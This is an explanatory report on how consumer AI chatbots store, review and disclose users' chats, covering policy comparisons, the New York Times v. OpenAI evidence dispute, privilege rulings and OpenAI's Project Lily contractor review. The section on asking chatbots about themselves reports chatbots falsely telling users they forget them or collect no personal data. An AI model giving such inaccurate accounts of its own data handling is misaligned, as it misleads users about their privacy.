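Anthropic's word "resumed" also matters because it can bring old messages under the new terms. Suppose the woman had shown Claude an earlier letter in May 2025, before the change, and returned to the same chat that November with the training switch on. A follow-up question there would have brought the May letter under the new terms, with training and five years of storage. If she had asked it in a new chat, the letter would have stayed under the old terms.

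## What comparisons of privacy policies found, and why so much is undisclosed

A user would have to read Anthropic's terms closely to learn that reopening an old chat can bring it under new rules. Few people do, but several groups of researchers have closely read the terms of many companies.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, covered the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to pages about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the documents linked from its sign-up pages, chat window and settings, for 28 documents in total.

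They then coded the documents, marking each passage by topic, to learn whether a company trained on chats, what personal data it collected for that purpose and how a user could refuse. Most of the topics came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, a state law that all six companies must follow when they serve Californians. It requires a privacy policy to give a "comprehensive description" of what a business does with personal information. The law has no categories for AI training, so the team added its own. One member coded each document and another checked the result, both by hand, because the team did not trust language models to do it accurately.

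Christakis studied ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using documents and settings screens captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study covered adults typing into personal accounts and left out voice chats and business services. Where a company's documents were incomplete or contradictory, Christakis recorded that as a finding rather than guessing what the company meant.

Neither study audited companies' actual practices. A policy that allows training on chats doesn't show how many chats the company uses, or whether it uses any. King and colleagues write that companies whose policies use the word "may" are training on chats unless they explicitly rule it out. That is an inference from the wording, though a cautious user should probably assume the same.

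### Training unless the user objects

The table gives some of King and colleagues' results as of May 2025, updated for Anthropic's switch to training by default that August. "Not specified" means the documents did not address the point or were ambiguous.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Offers a clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on data from its other products |
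|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

King and colleagues' best-known finding is that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the others because its written policies did not mention AI training. The team relied instead on a notice in the Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep chats to improve its services, "including AI models." The notice is fairly clear, but someone who read only the policies would not have known about it.

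Christakis reached the same conclusion about training for all five services, though DeepSeek told users in its documents that they could opt out without explaining where to find the setting. As with ChatGPT, Grok's opt-out did not cover conversations that users had rated. The company mentioned this on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out.

Most providers also reserved the right to use chats for security and safety after a user had opted out of training. This could include training the classifiers that look for abuse, so chats from a user who has opted out may still help train a model, though not the one that answers questions.

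Google's change of November 2026 has made part of both studies out of date. Christakis criticised Gemini for making users give up their chat history to keep their chats out of training. They no longer have to do that, and Google may no longer train on everyone's chats by default.

Only Microsoft told users that it removed details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files. If the woman with the heart-clinic letter had uploaded it to Copilot as a document in May 2025, Microsoft's rules would have kept it out of training. A photo of the letter could have gone in, after Microsoft tried to remove personal data and blur any faces. Other companies may filter chats in similar ways without mentioning it in their policies.

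### What "indefinitely" covers

In their table, King and colleagues use "indefinitely" for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but elsewhere they write that every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. That broader claim fits Anthropic poorly, because by late 2026 it had published limits on how long it keeps even flagged chats and their scores. It fits Google better, because Google doesn't say how long it keeps data for security reasons.

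Companies without a fixed retention period can also differ a lot. ChatGPT users can usually end storage of an ordinary chat by deleting it. Meta said in its policy that it kept information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", among other purposes, which lets Meta decide how long to keep it.

How long providers store chats matters more when other people can read them. Christakis found that all five providers allowed staff or contractors to read chats, but only Google prominently warned users about this. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did not give a separate storage period for chats that people had read. No provider committed to telling users when someone had opened one of their chats.

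### Children's chats and data from other products

King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, but the strength of the evidence varies. Google stated that it would train on chats from users aged 13 to 18 if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating teenagers' chats differently, so the team inferred that they probably trained on them. The paper is inconsistent about whether the fourth company, Amazon, accepted teenagers. According to its table, Amazon did not, but according to its discussion, Amazon allowed accounts from the age of 13.

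Microsoft accepted teenagers but did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not check ages at sign-up. Christakis left minors out of the 2026 study and noted that providers had been adding age checks and separate arrangements for teenagers. The findings on children are therefore the part of the 2025 paper most likely to be out of date.

Some companies also train on data from their other products. Microsoft listed data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta used posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. King and colleagues found it hard to tell whether text written in Google Docs, for example, could be used to train Gemini.

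People can use Grok inside the social network X or on Grok's own site, and each has its own terms and training setting. Since 15 January 2026, X's terms have given the company a licence to use people's prompts and Grok's replies "for any purpose," including training. Christakis thought this licence appeared to undercut the setting that lets users refuse training. A lawyer might be able to reconcile the two, but an ordinary user could not tell which one applies.

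### Asking the chatbot about itself

Asking a chatbot what it does with personal information is much easier than reading six documents. Surfshark's *Data retention and AI chatbots* (2025) reports a test of this approach on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity. Researchers ran six scripted conversations on each chatbot. Each script contained 11 questions that revealed details about an invented person, such as a name, job or salary. At the end, they asked the chatbot to summarise everything it knew about the user, and then asked, "Can you forget everything you know about me?"

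Most of the answers to the last question were reassuring or evasive. Some chatbots said they forgot users automatically or did not collect personal details, while others pointed to a privacy page. Meta AI was the most consistent, linking to the page in five of six conversations, while other chatbots' answers varied between conversations. But the companies' privacy policies typically said that they collected and stored chat logs, account information and device details.

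The summaries are weaker evidence and show little about what providers keep after a conversation ends, because the facts about the invented users were all in the conversation still under way. Grok correctly listed 53 of the 54 facts and Gemini listed 26, which shows how freely each chatbot draws conclusions about a person.

Some of the summaries included information not in the scripts. ChatGPT once used the researcher's real name, apparently from the account. Gemini named the researcher's location in one conversation and Meta AI in three, which Surfshark attributed to the device's internet address. Surfshark sells a service that hides people's internet addresses, so it gains when readers worry about this. The result is still plausible, since Google states in its own notice that it collects users' approximate location.

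A model is an unreliable source on the system it runs in. What it learned in training about its provider's rules may be months out of date. It normally has no access to the provider's databases, so it can't check whether a classifier has flagged the chat or a reviewer has a copy. It generates answers by predicting likely text, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce a promise to forget in one chat and a link in the next. A reply such as "I have forgotten everything" deletes nothing unless the provider has connected the model to a tool that can erase saved data.

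When Christakis asked five chatbots in February 2026 whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users, Claude gave details of its provider's policy, including dates and storage periods, while Gemini gave general reassurances. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then advised precautions such as opting out of training, deleting the chat or keeping the best ideas to oneself. Christakis used the replies only as evidence of what users are told, because models can make up facts about their own services. A provider can improve a model's answers about its service by giving the model its current help pages.

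### Scores for disclosure

Storage periods are a small part of what AI companies could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information, such as where their training data came from. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year, Google lost six and Anthropic five.

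Some of this fall probably happened because the test became harder. The team made several questions stricter, 55 of the 100 were new, and only nine stayed the same. But companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Microsoft was among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

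The three questions that directly concern users' data are which of a company's products supply user data for training, how the company tells those users, and whether it has published a policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI got the point for the last question and Anthropic did not. Anthropic had published detailed retention periods by late 2026, but the team first gathered its information in May and June 2025, before Anthropic announced its five-year rule. A point shows only that a company has disclosed a policy, so a company that keeps chats forever could earn one.

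In its summary of the index, Stanford University (2025) called the entire industry opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how this affects society. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the rest, especially on questions about what goes into a model. This is probably because a business customer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, while someone opening a free account can't bargain this way and may never think to ask.

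### Why companies disclose so little

Some of the confusion comes from how the policies grow. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 providers, up to August 2025. They found that the policies were about 54% longer than those for ordinary software, required college-level reading skills and used a lot of vague wording. They also found that most changes between successive versions added text, and that the main causes of change were new products and regulators' actions.

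Companies can make their privacy rules hard to follow without intending to, because each new feature can bring another page. Tao and colleagues counted 24 help articles on privacy at Anthropic alone, and King and colleagues needed six documents to establish OpenAI's rules. Companies usually email customers about important changes to the main policy, but King and colleagues found that they don't do this for changes to the smaller pages.

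Vague wording is harder to justify. Christakis points out that "improve" can mean training a future model, adjusting how an existing one behaves, building abuse detectors or studying how people use the product. Most people would feel differently about each of these uses, yet one setting often covers several of them. Phrases such as "as long as necessary" are easier to justify when a lawsuit or an investigation is involved, because nobody knows in advance when it will end. But for ordinary chats, a company can set a maximum retention period, as Google does by default.

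Users also can't easily find out who sees their data. All five companies in Christakis's study promised in some form not to sell it, and Christakis regards these promises as genuine. But companies still pass chats to contractors for hosting, customer support or safety checks. These contractors are described in the policies only as "vendors" or "service providers," and it isn't clear which of them can read the text of a chat. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they regularly saw details identifying users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material they received. Using contractors can be necessary, and safety checks may protect users, but someone typing something private has no way of judging who might read it.

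The law requires descriptions more than numbers. California requires companies to list the kinds of personal information they collect, where it comes from, why they collect it and who receives it. That list does not include how many chats human reviewers read, how many chats classifiers flag by mistake or how often the company deletes data late. A newer California law, which applies from 2026, requires summaries of training data, but King and colleagues expect them to have little effect. None of these studies cites an outside audit of whether a consumer chatbot deletes chats on time.

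Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A public list of where they store logs and who can open them would help hackers. If fraudsters knew exactly which words triggered a flag, they could avoid them. Rivals would like to know where a company gets its training data. A company is also more likely to break a precise promise than a vague one.

These reasons don't explain most of what is missing. A company could publish how many chats human reviewers read last year without giving a hacker anything useful, although a very low figure might encourage someone who hoped to go unnoticed. It could also say how long it keeps those chats, as Google does. Anthropic has published how its classifiers work and how it looks for signs of abuse across an account, so it apparently didn't think this gave too much away. Wan and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the largest companies get middling scores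 because they want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

### Whether the documents have become clearer

Companies can fairly reply that users now have more information and control than they did in 2023. Every service Christakis studied except DeepSeek documented a private or temporary chat mode. OpenAI told users plainly that they could opt out of training without losing their chat history. Christakis considered the choice Anthropic gives new users at sign-up one of the more visible ways to opt out.

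These are improvements, and the studies would have had much less to compare without them. But users can easily miss how the settings interact. For example, a rating can override an opt-out. Christakis recommended ending that exception and offering a mode with stronger protections for subjects such as health.

In March 2026, Christakis also recommended that companies let people keep their chat history without allowing training, and that they not link storage periods to the training choice. Google adopted the first recommendation in November, although it's unclear whether the study had any influence. But with the same change, Google began storing temporary chats for longer, and King and colleagues had cited the earlier, shorter period as a privacy feature for other companies to build on. Someone relying on their 2025 paper might now choose a temporary chat in Gemini over one in ChatGPT because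 of a limit that no longer exists.

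## What court cases have brought out

Researchers who compare privacy policies have to rely on what companies say happens on their servers, but a company's opponents in a lawsuit can demand more. In the US, a procedure called discovery requires each side to hand over relevant evidence and lets lawyers question the other side's employees under oath. A judge can penalise a company that withholds evidence.

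A copyright case has revealed the most about stored chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and said that ChatGPT sometimes repeated the articles to users. Other publishers and a group of authors sued too, and a federal court in New York now handles many of these cases together. The publishers needed the chats to look for their articles in ChatGPT's replies, so the two sides have spent more than two years arguing about which chats OpenAI still had. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, rules on disputes over evidence, and Sidney Stein, the district judge, reviews her rulings.

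### The order to stop deleting

A company facing a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, even material it would normally delete. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still erasing chats. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that involved their articles. At a hearing that month, Wang imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. The chats most useful to the Times could therefore be deleted first.

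On 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats would add nothing to the billions it had kept and that the order disregarded its users' privacy. In *Order*, Wang (2025) refused on 16 May because OpenAI had not addressed her paywall example. She left open whether keeping everything was proportionate, and asked both sides to suggest limits. Law360 reported that Stein told OpenAI in June to keep preserving the logs.

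According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and the API, so paying for a personal account did not exempt a user. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which is sold to large employers, the education version, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no copies to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. It kept some of the data it had stored between April and September because the publishers still wanted it, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. It did not say when it would erase the data.

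The period probably starts in April, before the order, because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. Suppose the woman with the heart-clinic letter had deleted her chat on 20 April 2025. OpenAI might not have erased it until 20 May, when the order would have applied. If she had deleted it on 1 April, it should have been gone before the order.

### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

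The publishers also wanted to search the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI had kept under its usual practices. The dispute over how many chats the publishers could get revealed details of OpenAI's storage that are not in its help pages.

OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that it compresses chats before moving them to long-term "offline" storage, where only a few details, such as the date of the chat, remain searchable. To find every conversation that mentions the Times, it would have to decompress all the stored chats. Before they are compressed, chats stay in searchable tables for 30 days. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' joint motion for sanctions, quotes OpenAI as telling the court that even material marked for deletion stays in those tables for that period "so that we can go back".

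The publishers and OpenAI agreed to work from a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a method requiring more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked for 120 million, covering 23 months, before accepting 20 million as a first step. The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that the logs often ran to more than 5,000 words and might include addresses or passwords. In August the publishers chose the conversations from a list that showed details such as dates but not the text.

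OpenAI then de-identified the sample with software that removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer who gave the court five sworn statements about its systems, estimated that this would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. OpenAI told the court that it had not designed the process to remove information that is private but doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details or a trading strategy. The process would have removed the woman's name from the clinic's letter but left her diagnosis and the name of the drug. Researchers have tested whether someone could trace such a text back to its writer.

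The publishers' lawyers and experts may examine the sample under a protective order, the court's rules for handling confidential evidence. Wang later gave the authors' side the same access. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, technical controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant.

### Why the judges ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample

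In October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations. OpenAI refused and offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to their work. The publishers said this broke an earlier agreement, which OpenAI denied. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she declined to reconsider.

OpenAI's main argument was that the people who wrote these chats had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations had any specific connection with their articles, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to study the rest with software that sorts conversations by type, without showing anyone the text. It relied on a 2010 appeals ruling that a lower court should not have ordered the release of thousands of wiretapped calls without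 first limiting them to the relevant ones.

OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with an AI tool. The newspaper had argued partly that reporters may protect their sources. Ordinary users can't claim that protection, so the two sets of chats differ legally. But a patient's questions can be as private as a reporter's notes, and the reporters had lawyers to argue for them in court.

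In a November 2025 letter to Wang, the news plaintiffs called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* notes that one of the publishers' briefs is sealed, so outsiders can't follow the whole argument.

Wang found that every chat in the sample was relevant, because those that reproduced articles could support the publishers and the others could support OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards dealt with them. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) lists these as the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. OpenAI objected that the reduction did not help people whose chats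 were among the 20 million.

Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that lenient test, he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance.

His reason for setting the wiretap case aside could affect users beyond this lawsuit. He considered their privacy interest weaker because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them "in the normal course of its business". By that reasoning, users have a weaker claim to keep their chats private partly because the provider stores them. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI on related grounds, arguing that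 a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all this data.

Wang had also asked why OpenAI should be treated differently from Anthropic, which handed over a complete sample of five million prompts and replies in a California case brought by the music publisher Concord. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered the sample, and that the California judge therefore never had to weigh users' privacy. If that is right, it helps OpenAI's legal argument but is worrying for users, who can't contest a demand for their chats if they never hear of it and so depend on the provider to object.

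### What the publishers say OpenAI already had

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The chats dated from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text. Wang put off a decision on penalties.

On 9 July the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations, by The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) count, filed a full motion for sanctions. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work, tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, and make OpenAI pay some of their costs. The table separates their main allegations from what Wang has said or decided.

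| The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's position | Judge Wang |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI said it could not search its chats for their articles, although it had already run such searches | Its internal tests answered a different question, and it had no tool for searching everything | No decision |
| It went on deleting chats after the order of 13 May 2025 | It told the court that month that it was taking what steps it could | Said in February 2026 that it was still an issue "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with" |
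| It blacked out so much of the sample that nobody could use it | The redactions were "intentionally robust" | Called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January 2026 |
| Monaco, its witness, came unprepared, and its lawyers obstructed the questioning | Rejects the accusations of misconduct in general | Found his answers insufficient and the lawyers' objections obstructive, and ordered a second round of questions |

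Only the last row records formal findings. The remark about unusable data came after OpenAI had used an AI tool to redact the sample. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang calculated as over a thousand per conversation. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week later. The publishers say that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses, which shows how hard it is to remove personal details from chats automatically without also removing information that someone needs.

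The most important disclosure for users is that, according to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had gathered a different collection of 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations by June 2023. It was for Project Giraffe, a set of internal tests of how often the chatbot repeated text. The publishers say they learned this properly only when they questioned Monaco for the second time, in April 2026. Hardly anyone now disputes that the collection exists, and OpenAI itself wrote that it came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million.

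OpenAI's rules allow it to keep de-identified copies of chats after users delete the originals. The lawsuit showed that it still had tens of millions of these copies about three years after making them. If someone confided in ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 and deleted the chat a year later, the text may still be in that collection, without their name.

OpenAI told the publishers in May 2026 that the collection had been on a computer set up for their inspections since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense, given how hard OpenAI had fought to keep it from them. If OpenAI is right, its opponents could have opened 78 million chats while it was arguing that giving them 20 million would intrude too much on users' privacy.

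### When deleting is the accusation

The publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence in two ways, which they treat as equally harmful. They say it compressed tens of billions of chats on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable, and also erased almost all its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or kept out of their history.

A compressed chat is still in storage, and OpenAI can unpack it, as it did for the sample. But OpenAI has told the court that it cannot restore the erased chats, which it had promised to erase. It faces penalties for losing them, so it had good reason to recover them if it could. This is some of the best public evidence that ChatGPT's delete button removes the ordinary copy, and it comes from people who think OpenAI should have kept the chats.

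It is less clear whether OpenAI kept all deleted chats while the preservation order was in force. In June 2025 OpenAI said publicly that the order forced it to keep them and that it was storing them in a separate, secure system. The publishers allege that it considered complying, decided this would be hard and took no steps to do so. More than a million chats, about 5% of the sample, disappeared before OpenAI could deliver them. If the publishers are right, OpenAI was erasing some people's chats while telling them that a court order prevented it.

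The evidence for this charge is hard to assess. The parts of Monaco's testimony that the publishers rely on are redacted. It also matters when each chat disappeared, because the publishers chose the sample in August and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September. The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced "another 5%" of the sample on its own initiative, but the figure they give for chats lost to a processing error, 731,402, is less than 4% of the 20 million chats in the sample.

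OpenAI answered the motion on 14 August, arguing that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine practices in a hard-fought case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). MLex reported the complaint in blunter terms in *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*. In July, Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026) had already quoted an OpenAI spokesman who called the allegations false and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case because its own arguments were weakening.

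Wang first responded to the sanctions motion by telling the two sides to propose a timetable for written arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's timeline of the lawsuit listed no ruling on sanctions as of 25 November 2026. The company uses that page to publicise its victories, so it might not mention a defeat, but the allegations in the first three rows of the table should still count as unproven.

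### Whether a chat can be privileged

Chats can also become evidence against the people who wrote them. Legal privilege lets people keep some communications out of court, such as those with their lawyer. In 2026, American judges began ruling on whether chatbot conversations qualify, and two decisions that February reached different conclusions.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a finance executive charged with fraud had used Claude to work through his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York court as Wang and Stein, ruled that prosecutors could use them because Claude is not a lawyer and the man's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the man could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose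 them to authorities. He cited Stein's reasoning about chats that users hand over voluntarily, and suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had directed the work.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman was suing a company in Michigan without a lawyer, and the company demanded records of her use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make her hand them over. He relied on a separate rule that protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. People normally lose that protection only by letting the material reach their opponent. In his view, programs like ChatGPT are tools rather than people, so typing material into one does not give it away.

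The facts explain part of the difference, since the woman was acting as her own lawyer. The judges also disagreed about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling an outsider. Neither decision binds other courts or helps much with everyday confidences. If the woman with the heart condition sued the maker of her drug, what she told her doctor would have some legal protection, but she would probably struggle to claim the same for her questions to a chatbot.

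Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for something like "AI privilege" in June 2025 while objecting to the preservation order, and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The argument for such a privilege is that people already ask chatbots about their health and their marriages, and some would ask less candidly, or not at all, if an opponent could read the answers in court.

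Lawyers and doctors have professional duties of confidentiality and can lose their licences for breaking them. Chatbot providers have no such duties, which is one objection to giving ChatGPT conversations the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor. It would be odd to protect them this way while OpenAI went on using them for training and to choose advertisements.

Critics can also point out that Altman proposed the privilege while his own company was trying to keep chats from its opponents. A badly drafted privilege could make it harder to prove that a chatbot had harmed someone. A law could avoid this by following the existing privilege, which belongs to the client, who can give it up. Users or their families could then disclose chats that the provider wanted to keep out of court. But no privilege would limit how long the provider stored the chats, and they could still leak.

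### Police and governments

In the United States, police generally need a judge's warrant to make a provider hand over the text of stored messages, though they can get some account details with a lesser legal demand. They can ask the provider to preserve a person's records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the provider may hand over messages without a warrant.

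*Forbes* reported in October 2025 on the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts. The government then asked OpenAI to identify who had typed them. Police more often start with a suspect and ask for that person's messages, but a request that starts with the text can succeed only if the provider has kept the prompts in a form it can search and link to an account.

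OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data. According to the same *Forbes* report, it received 71 in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT, but they are two years old and predate the first known warrant.

Counts of government requests also leave out private lawsuits. The 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to give the publishers would not appear in such a tally, although they outnumber the accounts in it by about 150,000 to one. Anyone relying on the tally alone would badly underestimate how many chats the company hands over under legal pressure.

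### How far sworn evidence goes

People who make statements to a court risk penalties if they lie, but they usually answer only the question they are asked. In August 2025 Monaco swore that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual conversations out of OpenAI's main offline storage. The publishers treat this as false because of the 78 million chats. His statement could still be true if OpenAI had copied those chats before they went into offline storage, though a court might find it misleading.

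A company may also know less about its own records than outsiders assume. The news plaintiffs quote a letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. A privacy policy can hardly give a complete account of records that the company itself has not fully documented.

Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, and only a few points concern Anthropic. It emerged because publishers with a great deal of money at stake paid lawyers to look for copied articles. The lawyers had no reason to ask how many chats human reviewers had read, or whether OpenAI's backups expired on time.

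Some of the answers the publishers did get remain secret. OpenAI told them what share of all ChatGPT conversations it had deleted between the launch in 2022 and late March 2025, but that number is blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

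## What leaks, exposed chats and a bankruptcy have shown

Documents leaked from OpenAI in September 2026 partly showed who reads people's chats, which the copyright case had not revealed. Other chats have become public through badly designed share buttons and databases without passwords. In autumn 2026, the bankrupt company behind the chatbot service Character.AI offered its users' chat histories for sale along with the rest of its business.

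One such case is enough to prove that a company kept a copy. Outsiders usually can't tell how common a practice is, because they rarely get the number of chats involved or the total number the company holds.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the users' prompts. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations, and their ratings were meant to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. One person who worked with the prompts did not think users would "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

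The reviewers judged whether ChatGPT had answered the question and marked it down for condescension, emojis or stock chatbot phrasing, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's report. The rules barred ChatGPT from claiming experiences, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". The work paid more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer called it "very rote". Project Lily's reviewers were not looking for crimes or emergencies, and separate safety teams look for threats of harm.

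An ordinary chat can therefore reach a human reader without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI would want to know, for example, whether ChatGPT is clear and tactful when answering questions like the woman's about her heart-clinic letter.

Reviewers did not see usernames, and OpenAI first ran a model called Privacy Filter over the chats to remove personal details. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI also admitted to 404 Media that sensitive details could get through, especially in short chats. Short chats are probably harder to filter because software often needs the surrounding words to recognise a name. The name is obvious in a letter that begins "Dear Mrs Hill", but it could easily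 pass for something else in a hurried message such as "Hill 5 mg warfarin, ibuprofen ok?"

The reviewers could also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had previously used ChatGPT for and where they might live. The summary weakens the filter's protection because it draws on many conversations. Even if the filter had removed the woman's name from the letter, a reviewer might still have learned from the summary that she taught at a school in a particular town.

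The evidence for all this is good, although the public knows the documents only through one news site. OpenAI did not deny that the programme existed, and its admission about the filter makes sense only if people read the chats. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users about this, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page.

OpenAI's written rules allow contractors to open chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, stressed that nobody had hacked anything and no access control had failed. Human rating is a standard part of training language models, and Cornelißen thought the programme was newsworthy for its size and its use of real chats. OpenAI's policy refers to "a limited number" of authorised people and service providers, and few users would have guessed from that phrase that the number was in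 the hundreds.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who switch the setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers before the review. But for existing users, the setting was on unless they had turned it off in the August 2025 pop-up window. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalising its AI may see some.

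On 16 September, two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, which needs a judge's approval to proceed on behalf of a larger group. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI can answer that its help pages described the practice and that users could opt out, so the case may depend on whether describing it on a page few people read counts as telling users. European law has its own rule about telling people who receives their data.

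The figure of "millions" is plausible. If 300 reviewers each read 100 conversations a day for 250 working days, they would read 7.5 million in a year. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if every conversation came from a different person, reviewers would have read chats from fewer than 1% of users. The workloads are invented, and the real total could be several times higher or lower.

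### Chats that users published by mistake

Journalists and security researchers have found several large collections of chats that strangers could read. In some cases, the provider or an app's maker had left a system open. In others, users had published the chats themselves, often without realizing it.

| Service | What strangers could read | Known extent | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Chat text, secret keys and technical records in an open database | More than a million lines of logs | Closed the database within an hour of the warning |
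| Meta AI app, June 2025 | Posts in a public feed | No count published | Said chats stay private unless users take several steps to post them; later added a warning |
| ChatGPT, July and August 2025 | Shared chats that search engines had listed | Nearly 4,500 in a first search; nearly 100,000 in a researcher's collection | Withdrew the option and worked with search engines to remove the pages |
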